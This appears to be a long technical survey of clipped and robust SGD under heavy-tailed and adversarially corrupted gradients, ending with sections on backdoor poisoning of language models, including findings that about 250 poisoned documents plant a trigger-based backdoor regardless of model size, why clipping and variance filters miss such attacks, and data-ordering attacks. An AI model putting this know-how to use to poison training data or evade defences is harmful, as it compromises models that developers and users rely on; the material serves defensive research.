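Many papers write $p$ for $s$. At $s=2$ the moment bound is the variance bound $\nu^2$ of the previous section, which equals $\sigma^2d/n$ for linear regression at $w^*$ with $\Sigma=I$. For $s<2$ the variance may be infinite. For example, noise that exceeds $u$ with probability $u^{-1.6}$ for $u \ge 1$ has tail order 1.5 and infinite variance.

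Clipping gives up a little accuracy on average in exchange for a hard limit on each step. Split the error of a clipped gradient into its mean given the past, $b_t$, and the rest:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g_t)-\nabla F(w_t)=b_t+\xi_t .$$

The bias $b_t$ is small if $\kappa$ is at least twice the length of the true gradient. Clipping then changes $g_t$ only when the noise is longer than $\kappa/2$, and shortens it by at most the length of the noise, so the moment bound gives $\|b_t\|\le2\nu^s\kappa^{1-s}$. The remaining errors $\xi_t$ have mean zero given the past, so their sum is a martingale. Each has length at most $2\kappa$ and expected squared length at most $2\nu^s\kappa^{2-s}$, even when the variance of $g_t$ is infinite.

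*Freedman's inequality* uses both of these limits. Let $Y_t$ be the component of $\xi_t$ along a unit vector that the learner fixes before $g_t$ arrives. If $|Y_t|\le a$ and the conditional variances add up to at most $V$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every running total up to step $T$ is at most

$$\sqrt{2V\log(1/\delta)}+2a\log(1/\delta).$$

For $s=2$, $\nu=1$, $T=10^6$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\kappa=380$, Freedman's inequality bounds the total by about 15,800, or 0.016 per step. Pinelis's inequality, which uses only the limit of $2\kappa$ on each error, gives a bound of about 3 million.

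Raising $\kappa$ reduces the bias but increases the second term of Freedman's bound. The two are of the same order when $\kappa=\nu\,(T/\log(1/\delta))^{1/s}$, and the average error per step is then at most

$$8\,\nu\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}\right)^{(s-1)/s}.$$

The failure probability enters only through a logarithm, as it did for median-of-means.

### A budget of q corrupted gradients

Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, add an adversary to this analysis. At each step the adversary sees the clean gradient and may replace it by any vector, up to $q$ times in $T$ steps. It knows the past but not the future random draws. The expected loss $F$ must be convex, its gradient must be Lipschitz with constant $L$, and $w_1$ must lie within a known distance $R$ of $w^*$. Let $\Gamma=q+\log(8/\delta)$. The learner uses

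$$\kappa=\max\left\{4LR,\;\nu\Big(\frac{T}{\Gamma}\Big)^{1/s}\right\},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{R}{128\,\kappa\,\Gamma}\cdot\frac{T-t+1}{T},$$

so the step size falls linearly to almost zero. Theorem 4 of the paper states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final parameter satisfies

$$F(w_{T+1})-F(w^*)\;\le\;1024\,LR^2\,\frac{\Gamma}{T}+256\,\nu R\left(\frac{\Gamma}{T}\right)^{(s-1)/s}.$$

Replacing a gradient changes its clipped value by at most $2\kappa$, so all the replacements together add at most $2\kappa q$ to the accumulated error. This is why the budget $q$ is added to the logarithm. With this threshold, the accumulated bias is at most $2\kappa\Gamma$ and the martingale adds at most a constant multiple of $\kappa\Gamma$, so the total is still of order $\kappa\Gamma$.

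An adversary that chooses which gradients to replace can bias the ones it leaves alone. If it replaces only gradients that point left, the remaining ones point right on average. Jiang and colleagues therefore centre the clean gradient before the adversary acts and count the whole replacement as a separate error, which avoids assuming that the remaining gradients are unbiased.

The errors are also multiplied by the distance from $w_t$ to $w^*$, which is not bounded in advance. To bound it, the proof considers the first time $w_t$ leaves the ball of radius $2R$ around $w^*$. All the bounds apply up to that time, and they show that the squared distance is still below $2R^2$, so $w_t$ never leaves the ball.

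Many earlier guarantees cover the parameters averaged over all steps, so they give little information about the final parameters. To bound the final loss, Jiang and colleagues compare each step with a moving reference point instead of $w^*$. The point starts at $w^*$ and shifts towards the parameters visited so far. When the step sizes fall linearly, the losses at intermediate steps drop out of the inequality and the final loss remains.

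### How large the bound is

The table evaluates the theorem for $T=10^6$ and $\delta=0.01$. The noise factor is $(\Gamma/T)^{(s-1)/s}$, before the constant of 256.

| Replaced gradients $q$ | Noise factor, $s=2$ | Noise factor, $s=1.5$ | First term, in units of $LR^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 10.2 |

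The excess loss is at most $LR^2/2$ before any training, so the theorem is uninformative once $\Gamma/T$ exceeds $1/2048$. Here that is about 480 replaced gradients, or 0.05% of the stream.

Much of this comes from slack in the constants. In the proof, $q'$ replacements add at most $R^2q'/(16\Gamma)$ to the bound on the squared distance. The other terms total about $1.3R^2$, and the proof works as long as the sum stays below $4R^2$. The bound on the final loss has similar room. The same inequalities therefore hold for up to $40\Gamma$ replacements, with an error bound twice as large. A learner that expects 1,000 replacements can run the algorithm with $q=19$. The first term then falls from $1.03\,LR^2$ to $0.05\,LR^2$, and the noise term at $s=2$ from $8.1\,\nu R$ to $2.6\,\nu R$.

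The learner still needs to know $q$ roughly, because $q$ sets both the threshold and the step size. If the true value is far above the assumed one, the guarantee no longer holds. Overestimating $q$ is safe but shortens the steps and increases the bound. The learner also needs to know $T$, $R$, $L$, $\nu$ and $s$.

Each gradient must also come from new data, as it does when workers draw fresh samples. In regression, the noise grows with $\|w-w^*\|$, so no finite $\nu$ bounds it for all $w$. The proof uses $\nu$ only inside the ball of radius $2R$, where a finite value exists but can be large. For Gaussian features with $\Sigma=I$, one sample per step, $d=1000$ and $R=10\sigma$, $\nu$ is about $634\sigma$, twenty times the value at $w^*$.

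No algorithm can improve the noise term's dependence on $q$. Jiang and colleagues construct two one-dimensional problems that differ only in rare gradients, each appearing with probability $q/(2T)$. The adversary replaces these gradients with ordinary ones. It expects to need only $q/2$ replacements, so with probability at least $1/2$ its budget is sufficient and the learner sees identical data in both problems. In one of them, with probability at least $1/4$, the excess loss is then at least

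$$\frac R2\min\left\{LR,\;\frac\nu2\Big(\frac{q}{2T}\Big)^{(s-1)/s}\right\}.$$

This is the same skewed population as before, except that the rare values are deleted instead of imitated. At $s=2$, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1,400.

### Comparison with robust mean estimation

If the adversary replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gradients and $T$ is large, $\Gamma/T$ is close to $\varepsilon$. At $s=2$, the average error per step is then of order $\nu\sqrt\varepsilon$, the familiar rate for estimating a mean under bounded variance. Longer training does not reduce this error, because the learner cannot tell whether the same source sends the unusual gradients every time.

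For regression with $\Sigma=I$, the excess loss is $\|w-w^*\|^2/2$, so a loss bound of order $\nu R\sqrt\varepsilon$ guarantees only that the distance to $w^*$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\nu R}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$. A learner can improve on this by running in stages, each starting from the previous result with a smaller $R$. The stages help until $R$ falls to order $\nu\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\nu R\sqrt\varepsilon$ is comparable to $R^2$. Since $\nu$ also grows with $R$, this works only if $\varepsilon$ is below order $1/d$ and the adversary does not concentrate its replacements in one stage.

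With one sample per step, $\nu\sqrt\varepsilon$ equals $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ near $w^*$. As with centred clipping, the factor $\sqrt d$ appears because the method limits only the length of each gradient.

Larger batches help only if the corruption is concentrated in a few of them. When whole batches are corrupted, $\nu$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and the rate becomes $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon/n}$. When corrupted samples are rare and scattered, the chance that a batch contains one is about $n$ times the chance that a single sample is corrupted, so the increase in corrupted steps cancels the reduction in noise. Clipping each sample's gradient before averaging works better.

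### Choosing a medoid within a mini-batch

A learner can also compare gradients within a mini-batch. It divides the samples into chunks, averages the gradients in each, and takes a step along the *medoid*, the chunk average closest to the others, for example by median distance.

Suppose more than half of the chunk averages lie within $r$ of the true gradient. Each of these accurate averages is within $2r$ of more than half of the chunk averages, so the medoid is too. Any two majorities overlap, so the medoid is within $2r$ of at least one accurate average, and therefore within $3r$ of the true gradient. With 256 samples, 1% scattered corruption and 32 chunks of eight, each chunk is clean with probability $0.99^8\approx0.92$, so more than half of the chunks are almost certainly clean.

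But $r$ is large in high dimensions. At $w^*$, an honest chunk average has an error of length about $\sigma\sqrt{d/8}$. The errors of different chunks are nearly perpendicular, so the distance between two honest averages is about $\sqrt2$ times that length. If an adversary places its chunk's average nearer to the true gradient than the honest averages are, it will be closer to all of them than they are to one another. The medoid rule will then select it, even if it is shifted by almost $\sigma\sqrt{d/8}$ in a harmful direction.

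One corrupted sample can move a chunk average anywhere, and about 92% of these mini-batches contain at least one. The adversary can therefore cause a shift of about $0.35\,\sigma\sqrt d$ at nearly every step. Clipping individual samples gives an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon}=0.1\,\sigma\sqrt d$, ignoring constants. The medoid rule is safer when most mini-batches are clean, because the adversary then controls few steps.

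### Which results for clean streams carry over

Lower bounds for clean streams also apply to corrupted ones, since an adversary can choose to do nothing. For smooth convex losses, Jiang and colleagues prove that the noise term $\nu R(\log(1/\delta)/T)^{(s-1)/s}$ is the best possible without corruption, up to a constant. Upper bounds for clean streams may not hold under corruption, because their proofs may fail when gradients are replaced.

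Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, obtains faster rates by distinguishing the noise's total size $\nu$ from its size $\nu_1$ in any single direction. The ratio $d_{\text{eff}}=\nu^2/\nu_1^2$ is an effective dimension, equal to $d$ in regression at $w^*$ when $\Sigma=I$. Freedman's inequality needs only the variance along one direction, while earlier proofs used the total. At $s=2$, the noise term for the averaged parameter falls from order $\nu R\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/T}$ to

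$$\frac{R}{\sqrt T}\Big(\nu+\sqrt{\nu\,\nu_1\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

With $d_{\text{eff}}=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is a little less than half as large, ignoring constants. For $s<2$, Liu's rates in expectation are below earlier lower bounds. This is possible because those bounds covered all noise with a given $\nu$, including noise concentrated in one direction.

The improved variance bound does not help against replacements, since an adversary can push in the same direction every time. Liu's sharper bound on the clipping bias might help. At $s=2$ and near $w^*$, the bias is of order $\nu\nu_1/\kappa$ instead of $\nu^2/\kappa$. Balancing this against a corruption error of $\varepsilon\kappa$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{\nu\nu_1\varepsilon}$, or $\sigma d^{1/4}\sqrt\varepsilon$ in regression. For $d=10{,}000$, this would be ten times smaller than $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, but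 it is only a heuristic because Liu's theorems do not cover corruption.

The moment condition is easier to relax. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the noise exceeds $u$ with probability at most $(\nu/u)^s$, which allows some distributions with an infinite $s$-th moment. For $s<2$, the bounds on the bias and squared error after clipping have the same powers of $\kappa$ as before. The corrupted-gradient proof uses no other facts about the size of the noise, so Theorem 4 should extend to this weaker condition with larger constants. At $s=2$, the bound on the squared error has an extra logarithmic factor, which Nekrasova and colleagues show is unavoidable.

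They also let the noise grow with the true gradient, as it does in regression. On a clean stream, this extra noise adds an error of order $T^{-2(s-1)/s}$, up to logarithms, which shrinks faster than the main term. With a fixed threshold $\kappa$, clipping bias leaves an error that more training does not remove, so a clean run should raise $\kappa$ in proportion to $T^{1/s}$. With a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of corruption, the best $\kappa$ stops growing at about $\nu\varepsilon^{-1/s}$, which for $\varepsilon=0.001$ is $32\nu$ at $s=2$ and $100\nu$ at $s=1.5$.

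For non-convex losses, the usual goal is to find a point where the gradient has length at most $\gamma$. Fradin, Sadiev and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, study the case where the gradients of the same sample at two nearby parameters are close in mean square. The number of samples needed then falls from order $\gamma^{-4}$ to $\gamma^{-3}$ at $s=2$, and from $\gamma^{-5}$ to $\gamma^{-3.5}$ at $s=1.5$. A method that normalizes a momentum vector achieves the improved rates in expectation.

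That method's guarantee does not apply here, because it combines gradients before limiting their length. If a learner uses ordinary momentum with $\beta=0.99$ and normalizes the result, one corrupted gradient a million times longer than the uncorrupted ones dominates the direction for about 900 steps. Clipping every gradient before it enters the momentum prevents this.

### Quantile clipping

*Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2024) sets the threshold at each $w$ to a quantile of the norm of clean gradients there, instead of setting $\kappa$ from $\nu$ and $s$. If the quantile is at level $1-\varepsilon$, clipping shortens a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean gradients. By Markov's inequality, the threshold at $w^*$ is then at most $\nu\varepsilon^{-1/s}$, which is the best fixed threshold, and it falls automatically if the noise is milder.

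The learner cannot observe this quantile, because it sees only one gradient at each $w$, and that gradient may be corrupted. In practice, Merad and Gaïffas use *rolling quantiles*, computed from the norms of recent gradients. If 10% of recent gradients are corrupt, the observed 80% quantile still lies between the 78% and 89% quantiles of the clean norms, but an adversary could raise the observed 90% quantile to the largest clean norm or beyond. The theorems cover only the ideal threshold, not the rolling one.

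Each gradient is corrupt with probability $\varepsilon<1/2$, independently of the others. Its distribution may depend on the current $w$, but the adversary cannot inspect clean gradients and remove selected ones, as it can in Theorem 4. The loss must be strongly convex with constant $\mu$, meaning that it curves upwards at least that much in every direction. The noise may grow with distance:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\nabla F(w)\|^s\big)^{1/s}\le A\,\|w-w^*\|+B .$$

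Convergence requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than the model's limit of one half. At quantile level $1-\varepsilon$, the condition is that $\varepsilon^{1-1/s}$ is below a constant times $\mu/(L+A)$. For Gaussian regression with $\Sigma=I$ and one sample per step, $A=\sqrt{d+1}$ at $s=2$, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most of order $1/d$. With 1,000 parameters, that is about 0.1%, ignoring constants.

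The step size is constant, so $w$ never settles at a single point. Merad and Gaïffas treat its path as a Markov chain, a random process whose next value depends only on the current one. They prove that the distribution of $w$ approaches a unique limit at a geometric rate from any start. This needs noise that can reach every region, for which a positive density is enough. If $\varepsilon$ is well below its limit and the step size is small, the root-mean-square distance from $w^*$ under the limiting distribution is of order

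$$\frac{B}{\mu}\,\varepsilon^{1-1/s}.$$

For regression with $s=2$, this is again $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, this time without running the algorithm in stages. The result also allows $s>2$, where the exponent of $\varepsilon$ is closer to 1. The noise that Tong and colleagues study, which includes lognormal distributions, has finite moments of every order, so any $s$ can be used, although $B$ grows with $s$. For sub-Gaussian gradients, the best choice of $s$ gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

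If the learner also keeps $w$ in a bounded region, large deviations under the limiting distribution are rare. Without corruption, the tails are Gaussian-like with a width proportional to $\sqrt\eta$, so smaller steps concentrate $w$ around $w^*$ but slow convergence. With corruption, the proven tail bound is only exponential, and smaller steps cannot remove the error caused by corruption.

### When the target drifts

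So far $w^*$ has been fixed. On a real stream it may move, for example when phone users adopt new words. The linearly decreasing step size is then unsuitable, because the learner reacts most slowly at the end.

Consider one-dimensional regression with $x=\pm1$, a target that moves by $v$ per step in one direction, and a constant step size $\eta$. If clipping rarely affects clean gradients, $w$ lags behind the target by about $v/\eta$, and noise makes it fluctuate with standard deviation about $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/2}$. The sum of the lag and the standard deviation is smallest at $\eta=2(v/\sigma)^{2/3}$. For $\sigma=1$ and $v=10^{-6}$, the best step size is 0.0002, which gives a lag of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Corruption shifts $w$ by up to about $\varepsilon\kappa$ more.

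Clipping also limits how fast $w$ can follow a moving target, since no step is longer than $\eta\kappa$. Suppose the target jumps by 100. With $\kappa=8$ and the same step size, $w$ needs about 57,500 steps to come within 8 of the new target, compared with 12,600 without clipping. Setting $\kappa$ to a rolling quantile of recent gradient norms shortens the delay, because almost all gradients become long after a real jump, and the threshold rises as the new norms fill the window. An adversary with a small share of the stream cannot raise the threshold this way. But a real change that affects only a small share of the data looks the same as corruption, so the learner will clip the gradients from that data too.

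## Gradient tails and poisoned data in neural network training

The guarantees for regression and clipped SGD assume that clean gradients have limited tails, that clean data vary enough in every direction, and that the learner draws its batches at random. Neural networks meet these conditions only partly. Measured gradients have more large deviations than Gaussian noise would produce, and clipping often helps ordinary training. But a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, without noticeably changing the average loss.

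### Early measurements of gradient tails

*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) models each coordinate of a batch gradient's error as a draw from a symmetric stable distribution with *tail index* $a$. The distribution is Gaussian when $a=2$. When $a<2$, its density falls off like $|x|^{-(a+1)}$, its variance is infinite, and only moments of order less than $a$ are finite.

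They estimated $a$ for fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets and found heavy tails in every configuration. Larger batches hardly changed the index, and the extended version, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), repeats this finding.

If that model were exactly right, averaging would help less than the earlier bounds assume. The average of $n$ independent stable variables with index $a>1$ has a distribution of the same shape as one of them, but narrower by a factor of $n^{1-1/a}$. For $a=1.5$ and $n=1000$, that factor is 10, compared with 32 when the variance is finite.

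Gradient noise cannot have infinite variance when the training set is fixed. Tong and colleagues define this noise as the difference between a batch gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. That set is finite, so the errors of its sample gradients are bounded, and the variance $V$ of a randomly drawn sample gradient is finite. The gradient of a batch of $n$ samples drawn at random with replacement then has variance exactly $V/n$, whatever the shape of the tail. The danger is instead that a few samples contribute most of $V$.

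In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) measured the length of the whole error vector instead. They froze each model at its starting parameters and computed this length for successive mini-batches. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the lengths stayed close to their mean. For the language model BERT, they varied widely, and the estimated variance had not settled after nearly ten million samples. BERT's noise became more concentrated as training went on.

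Zhang and colleagues also objected to treating coordinates as separate scalar samples. They found that an example from Şimşekli and colleagues looked well concentrated when they measured the whole vector.

The two methods can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a gradient error has a million independent Gaussian coordinates, 99% with standard deviation 1 and 1% with standard deviation 30. If we pool the coordinates, about 0.3% of the values exceed 30 in size, which is more than nine times the pooled standard deviation. A single Gaussian with that standard deviation would produce practically no values this large. Yet every coordinate is Gaussian, and the vector's length varies by only about 0.6%.

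Averaging over a larger batch shrinks all these coordinates by the same factor, so the pooled values keep their heavy-tailed shape at every $n$. This may be why batch size hardly affected the 2019 estimates. Rare, very large samples could also explain this, because an average of $n$ samples approaches a Gaussian only when $n$ is large enough for each batch to contain many of these rare samples. The estimates therefore do not settle whether batch gradients become more Gaussian as $n$ grows.

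Error lengths are the right quantity to measure for the clipped-SGD theorems, which assume a bound on a moment of the length. They are less informative about filters, which need a bound in every direction, because one direction can have heavy tails without much effect on a length that sums over millions of coordinates.

### Newer measurements in language models

In text data, rare tokens (words or parts of words) are an obvious source of rare large gradients. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) notes that a few tokens make up much of any text, while most tokens are rare. A feature that marks a rare token is like the rare feature in the regression example, which satisfies hypercontractivity only with a very large $C$.

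Several studies report heavy tails in language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, on web text and estimated the tail index using the methods of Şimşekli and colleagues. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a model with 70 million parameters on 1.4 billion tokens and describes its results as consistent with an index of about 1.5.

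*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports separate tail index estimates for parts of a model with 287 million parameters. The estimates were near 2 for the attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text. They were between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the last matrix in each feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. For an image network, they were 1.12 to 1.25. These estimates pool the coordinates of each matrix, so differences in scale within a matrix could lower them. They still suggest that no single tail index describes a whole network.

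In both studies that compared noise with gradient size, noise grew with the gradient, roughly linearly in the nanoGPT runs. This supports the bounds that let noise increase with distance from the optimum, as it does in regression.

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the lengths of errors during fine-tuning with mini-batches of four examples. At each of five checkpoints, it used 1,239 mini-batches from one question-answering dataset and 420 from another. It compared the observed lengths with lengths simulated from a fitted distribution with an infinite second moment, keeping only simulated values within the range of the data. This comparison can show whether the infinite-variance model fits within that range, but it cannot test the extreme values that make the variance infinite.

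The evidence is therefore much stronger for frequent large deviations than for any particular tail index. A learner can set its threshold from observed gradient norms, as in quantile clipping, rather than from an estimated $s$.

### Clipping before or after averaging

Standard training code clips the gradient of the whole batch once. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, clip each sample's gradient before averaging. Their analysis assumes that $\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^s\le M^s$ for a sample gradient $g$, with $1<s\le2$. If the $k$-th sample in a batch has the threshold $Mk^{1/s}$, the average $\hat g$ of the clipped gradients satisfies

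$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-\nabla F(w)\|^2\;\le\;8M^2\,n^{-2(s-1)/s}$$

at any fixed $w$. For $s=2$ this is the familiar rate of $1/n$. For $s=1.5$ it is $n^{-2/3}$, so a batch of 64 reduces the bound on the typical error by a factor of 4 instead of 8. The batch average still concentrates when the variance is infinite, only more slowly.

The method was tested on AlexNet, an image classifier, with the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 57.96% without clipping, 58.84% when the averaged gradient was clipped, and 64.64% when each sample's gradient was clipped. The method took 162 minutes instead of about 120, but it was already much more accurate when the unclipped run finished.

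Much of the difference comes from where the clipping is applied. At the best threshold found for batch gradients, clipping affected only about one batch in 750, because averaging had already shortened the gradients. Per-sample clipping shortened about 11 of the 64 gradients in each batch, or roughly a sixth, so it did more than remove a few extreme errors. A constant threshold also worked better than the increasing one in the theorem, with a validation accuracy of 60.20% against at most 59.42% after 40 epochs (passes through the data). Nobile and Grohs give no error bars for these runs, but the main gain of almost six percentage points is large.

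Per-sample clipping was too slow to be worthwhile for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, so Nobile and Grohs clipped the average gradients of groups of eight text sequences, then combined 64 groups into one step. Compared with clipping once per step, this lowered the final validation loss by 0.006 to 0.009 at three learning rates. The benefit was small compared with that of raising the learning rate from the lowest to the highest value, which lowered the loss by 0.057. Clipping groups added about 1% to the training time.

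Wang (2024), in *Revisit Micro-batch Clipping*, studied a stricter version that divides each mini-batch into micro-batches, averages the gradients in each, and shortens every average to the length of the shortest one. The table compares both approaches with their baselines.

| Model and data | Clipped unit | Baseline | Result with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | One sample | 58.84% accuracy, clipping after averaging | 64.64% |
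| GPT-2, web text | 8 sequences | Loss of 3.2922, clipping once per step | 3.2830 |
| Speech recognition, noisier test set | 4 samples | 3.99% word errors | 4.8% fewer errors |
| Image classifier, ImageNet | 32 samples | 81.8% accuracy | 83.3% |
| T5 language model, SuperGLUE tasks | 16 samples | Average accuracy | 0.1 points higher |

Micro-batch size mattered a great deal in the speech experiment. With one sample per micro-batch, word errors on the noisier test set rose from 3.99% to 4.86%. Every gradient is then shortened to the length of the shortest one, so a sample that the model has almost learned counts as much as one it gets badly wrong. With all 512 samples in one micro-batch, the algorithm as published changes nothing, because the only average is also the shortest. The error rate was then 4.03%, close to the original 3.99%, which suggests that chance differences between runs are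 much smaller than the gain with four samples per micro-batch.

Wang explains the gains by "draggers", natural samples whose gradients are large and perpendicular to the useful direction. To test this, he added artificial samples to the speech data and found that their gradients were nearly perpendicular to ordinary ones. But by the formula in the paper, ordinary gradients were 4 to 6 times as long as the artificial ones, which contradicts the assumption that draggers have large gradients, unless the printed ratio is inverted.

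Micro-batch clipping did worse on data from several distinct domains. On SuperGLUE, which combines language tasks of very different sizes, accuracy on the largest task (about 101,000 training examples) rose from 83.9% to 84.3%, while accuracy on smaller tasks fell. Wang suggests that the method treats gradients from small domains as draggers and advises against using it on unbalanced mixtures.

Clipping gradients to a common length can reduce the influence of a smaller domain. Suppose 90% of the micro-batches come from one domain and have gradients of length 1, while 10% come from another and have gradients of length 5 in a perpendicular direction. The average gradient has components of 0.9 and 0.5. Clipping each micro-batch gradient to length 1 leaves the first component unchanged but reduces the second to 0.1, so the smaller domain loses four fifths of its influence. Rules based on medians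 ignored rare digit classes for a similar reason.

Clipping also helps little when the noise is mild. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* reports that, in synthetic tests, plain averaging did best without added noise, while clipping helped when the noise was heavy-tailed.

### Why clipping need not stop a backdoor

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) proposed limiting gradients as a general defence against poisoned data. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned samples tended to have larger gradients than clean ones and to point in different directions. They tested a training method from privacy research that clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise. This method made models more robust to attacks on overall accuracy and made targeted attacks harder, but it failed against one strong attack that they considered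 unrealistic.

An attacker who knows about clipping can plant a backdoor without producing long gradients. We can see why by adding one feature to the regression example. The feature $x_T$ is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and its parameter $w_T$ starts at zero. No clean sample contains the trigger. The attacker adds samples with $x_T=1$ and labels 5 higher than they should be.

Suppose the other parameters are already correct and there is no noise. A poisoned sample then has the residual $w_T-5$, and its gradient along $x_T$ is also $w_T-5$. With one sample per step and a step size of 0.02, each poisoned sample removes 2% of the remaining distance to 5. After $k$ of them, ignoring their small effect on the other parameters, the remaining distance is

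$$5\times0.98^k .$$

This is 0.66 after 100 poisoned samples and 0.03 after 250. Clean samples have $x_T=0$, so they never move $w_T$ back. The result depends on the number of poisoned samples, and adding more clean samples would not change it.

Clipping the residuals at $\kappa=8$ has no effect, because they never exceed 5. Clipping at $\kappa=1$ slows the attack, which then needs 200 poisoned samples instead of 80 to bring the distance down to 1. But $w_T$ still reaches 5 eventually, because no gradient pulls the other way.

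The robust regression theorems do not apply here because they require a bounded condition number. Clean data do not vary along $x_T$, so the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is zero and the clean loss is the same for every value of $w_T$. A guarantee about the average clean gradient, such as Sever's, still holds, but the backdoored model satisfies it too.

A filter on gradient variance may also miss the attack. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples have a gradient component $t$ along the trigger, they add about $\varepsilon t^2$ to the variance. For $\varepsilon=0.0000016$ and $n=1$, the added variance stays below $\sigma^2$ until $t$ reaches about $790\sigma$. A filter could use a lower limit in directions where most samples hardly vary, but it would then also remove clean samples that contain rare tokens.

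### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets dilute a backdoor. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, three per configuration.

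The backdoor is meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the increases were above 200 at the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The filter example uses the latter figure as $\varepsilon$. The attack worked even though almost every mini-batch was clean, whereas a scattered corruption rate of 1% leaves few mini-batches clean.

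They then varied how the poison was distributed over batches. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Each batch had 1,024 samples. Poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and between 10% and 50% of the samples in them were poisoned.

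At a given density, the number of poisoned samples the model had seen determined the success rate, and the number of clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference. This matches the regression example. The paper describes these runs inconsistently. It gives their length as both 100 and 300 steps, and it states poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5%, while these densities and frequencies imply 2% to 50%.

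At higher densities the model needed more poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues suggest that it has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Clipping the whole batch gradient could produce this pattern, because a batch with 500 poisoned samples could then move the model only slightly further than one with 100. But the experiments varied the amount and placement of the poison, not the clipping threshold, so they do not measure how much clipping slows an attack.

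Another test used batches in which every sample was poisoned, as in the batch model of corruption. Four such batches were enough for a high success rate at each of three checkpoints, including those after 35,000 and 142,000 clean batches. Five poisoned batches would be 0.0035% of the 143,000 batches in Pythia's full training run. A model trained on five of them and then on 995 clean batches scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks, so a check of average performance would not have revealed the backdoor.

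Unlike in the regression example, further clean training slowly weakened the neural network's backdoor, probably because the trigger's effect depends on parameters that clean text also uses. Supervised fine-tuning that taught the models to answer German questions in English weakened the backdoor much faster and reduced its success rate in Pythia almost to zero.

The number of poisoned samples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 samples in total. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and more complex behaviour may need more data.

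### Clean samples in a harmful order

An attacker can also cause harm without changing any sample. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only the order in which a learner receives its data. They found that this attacker could slow or prevent learning, or make the model learn behaviour the attacker chose.

These attacks work because the variance of a batch gradient falls to $V/n$ only if the samples in the batch are independent. For example, suppose a one-dimensional regression with $x=1$ and $\sigma=1$ has 1,000 clean samples with Gaussian noise, divided into ten batches of 100. In random batches, the average noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If an attacker first sorts the samples by their noise, the last batch contains the top tenth, whose average noise is about 1.75, and the batch averages vary almost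 as much as the individual samples.

At a fixed $w$, the ten batch gradients still have the same overall average, because they contain the same samples. But SGD changes $w$ after every batch, so the most recent batches have more influence. If SGD starts at $w=w^*$ with a step size of 0.1 and takes the sorted batches from lowest to highest noise, the final $w$ is about 0.19 from $w^*$, compared with a typical distance of 0.02 for batches in random order.

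All these samples are genuine and few have unusual gradients, so clipping does not help much. Still, none of the sorted batches meets the definition of a good batch. The martingale argument also fails, because an attacker who chooses the next batch can change the mean of its gradient given the past.

The position of poisoned data can matter even when nobody sorts the clean samples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, spreading the poison evenly worked best, and placing it all at the beginning mostly failed. Placing it all at the end worked with a constant step size, given about 100 poisoned samples, but failed when the step size fell linearly to a low value.

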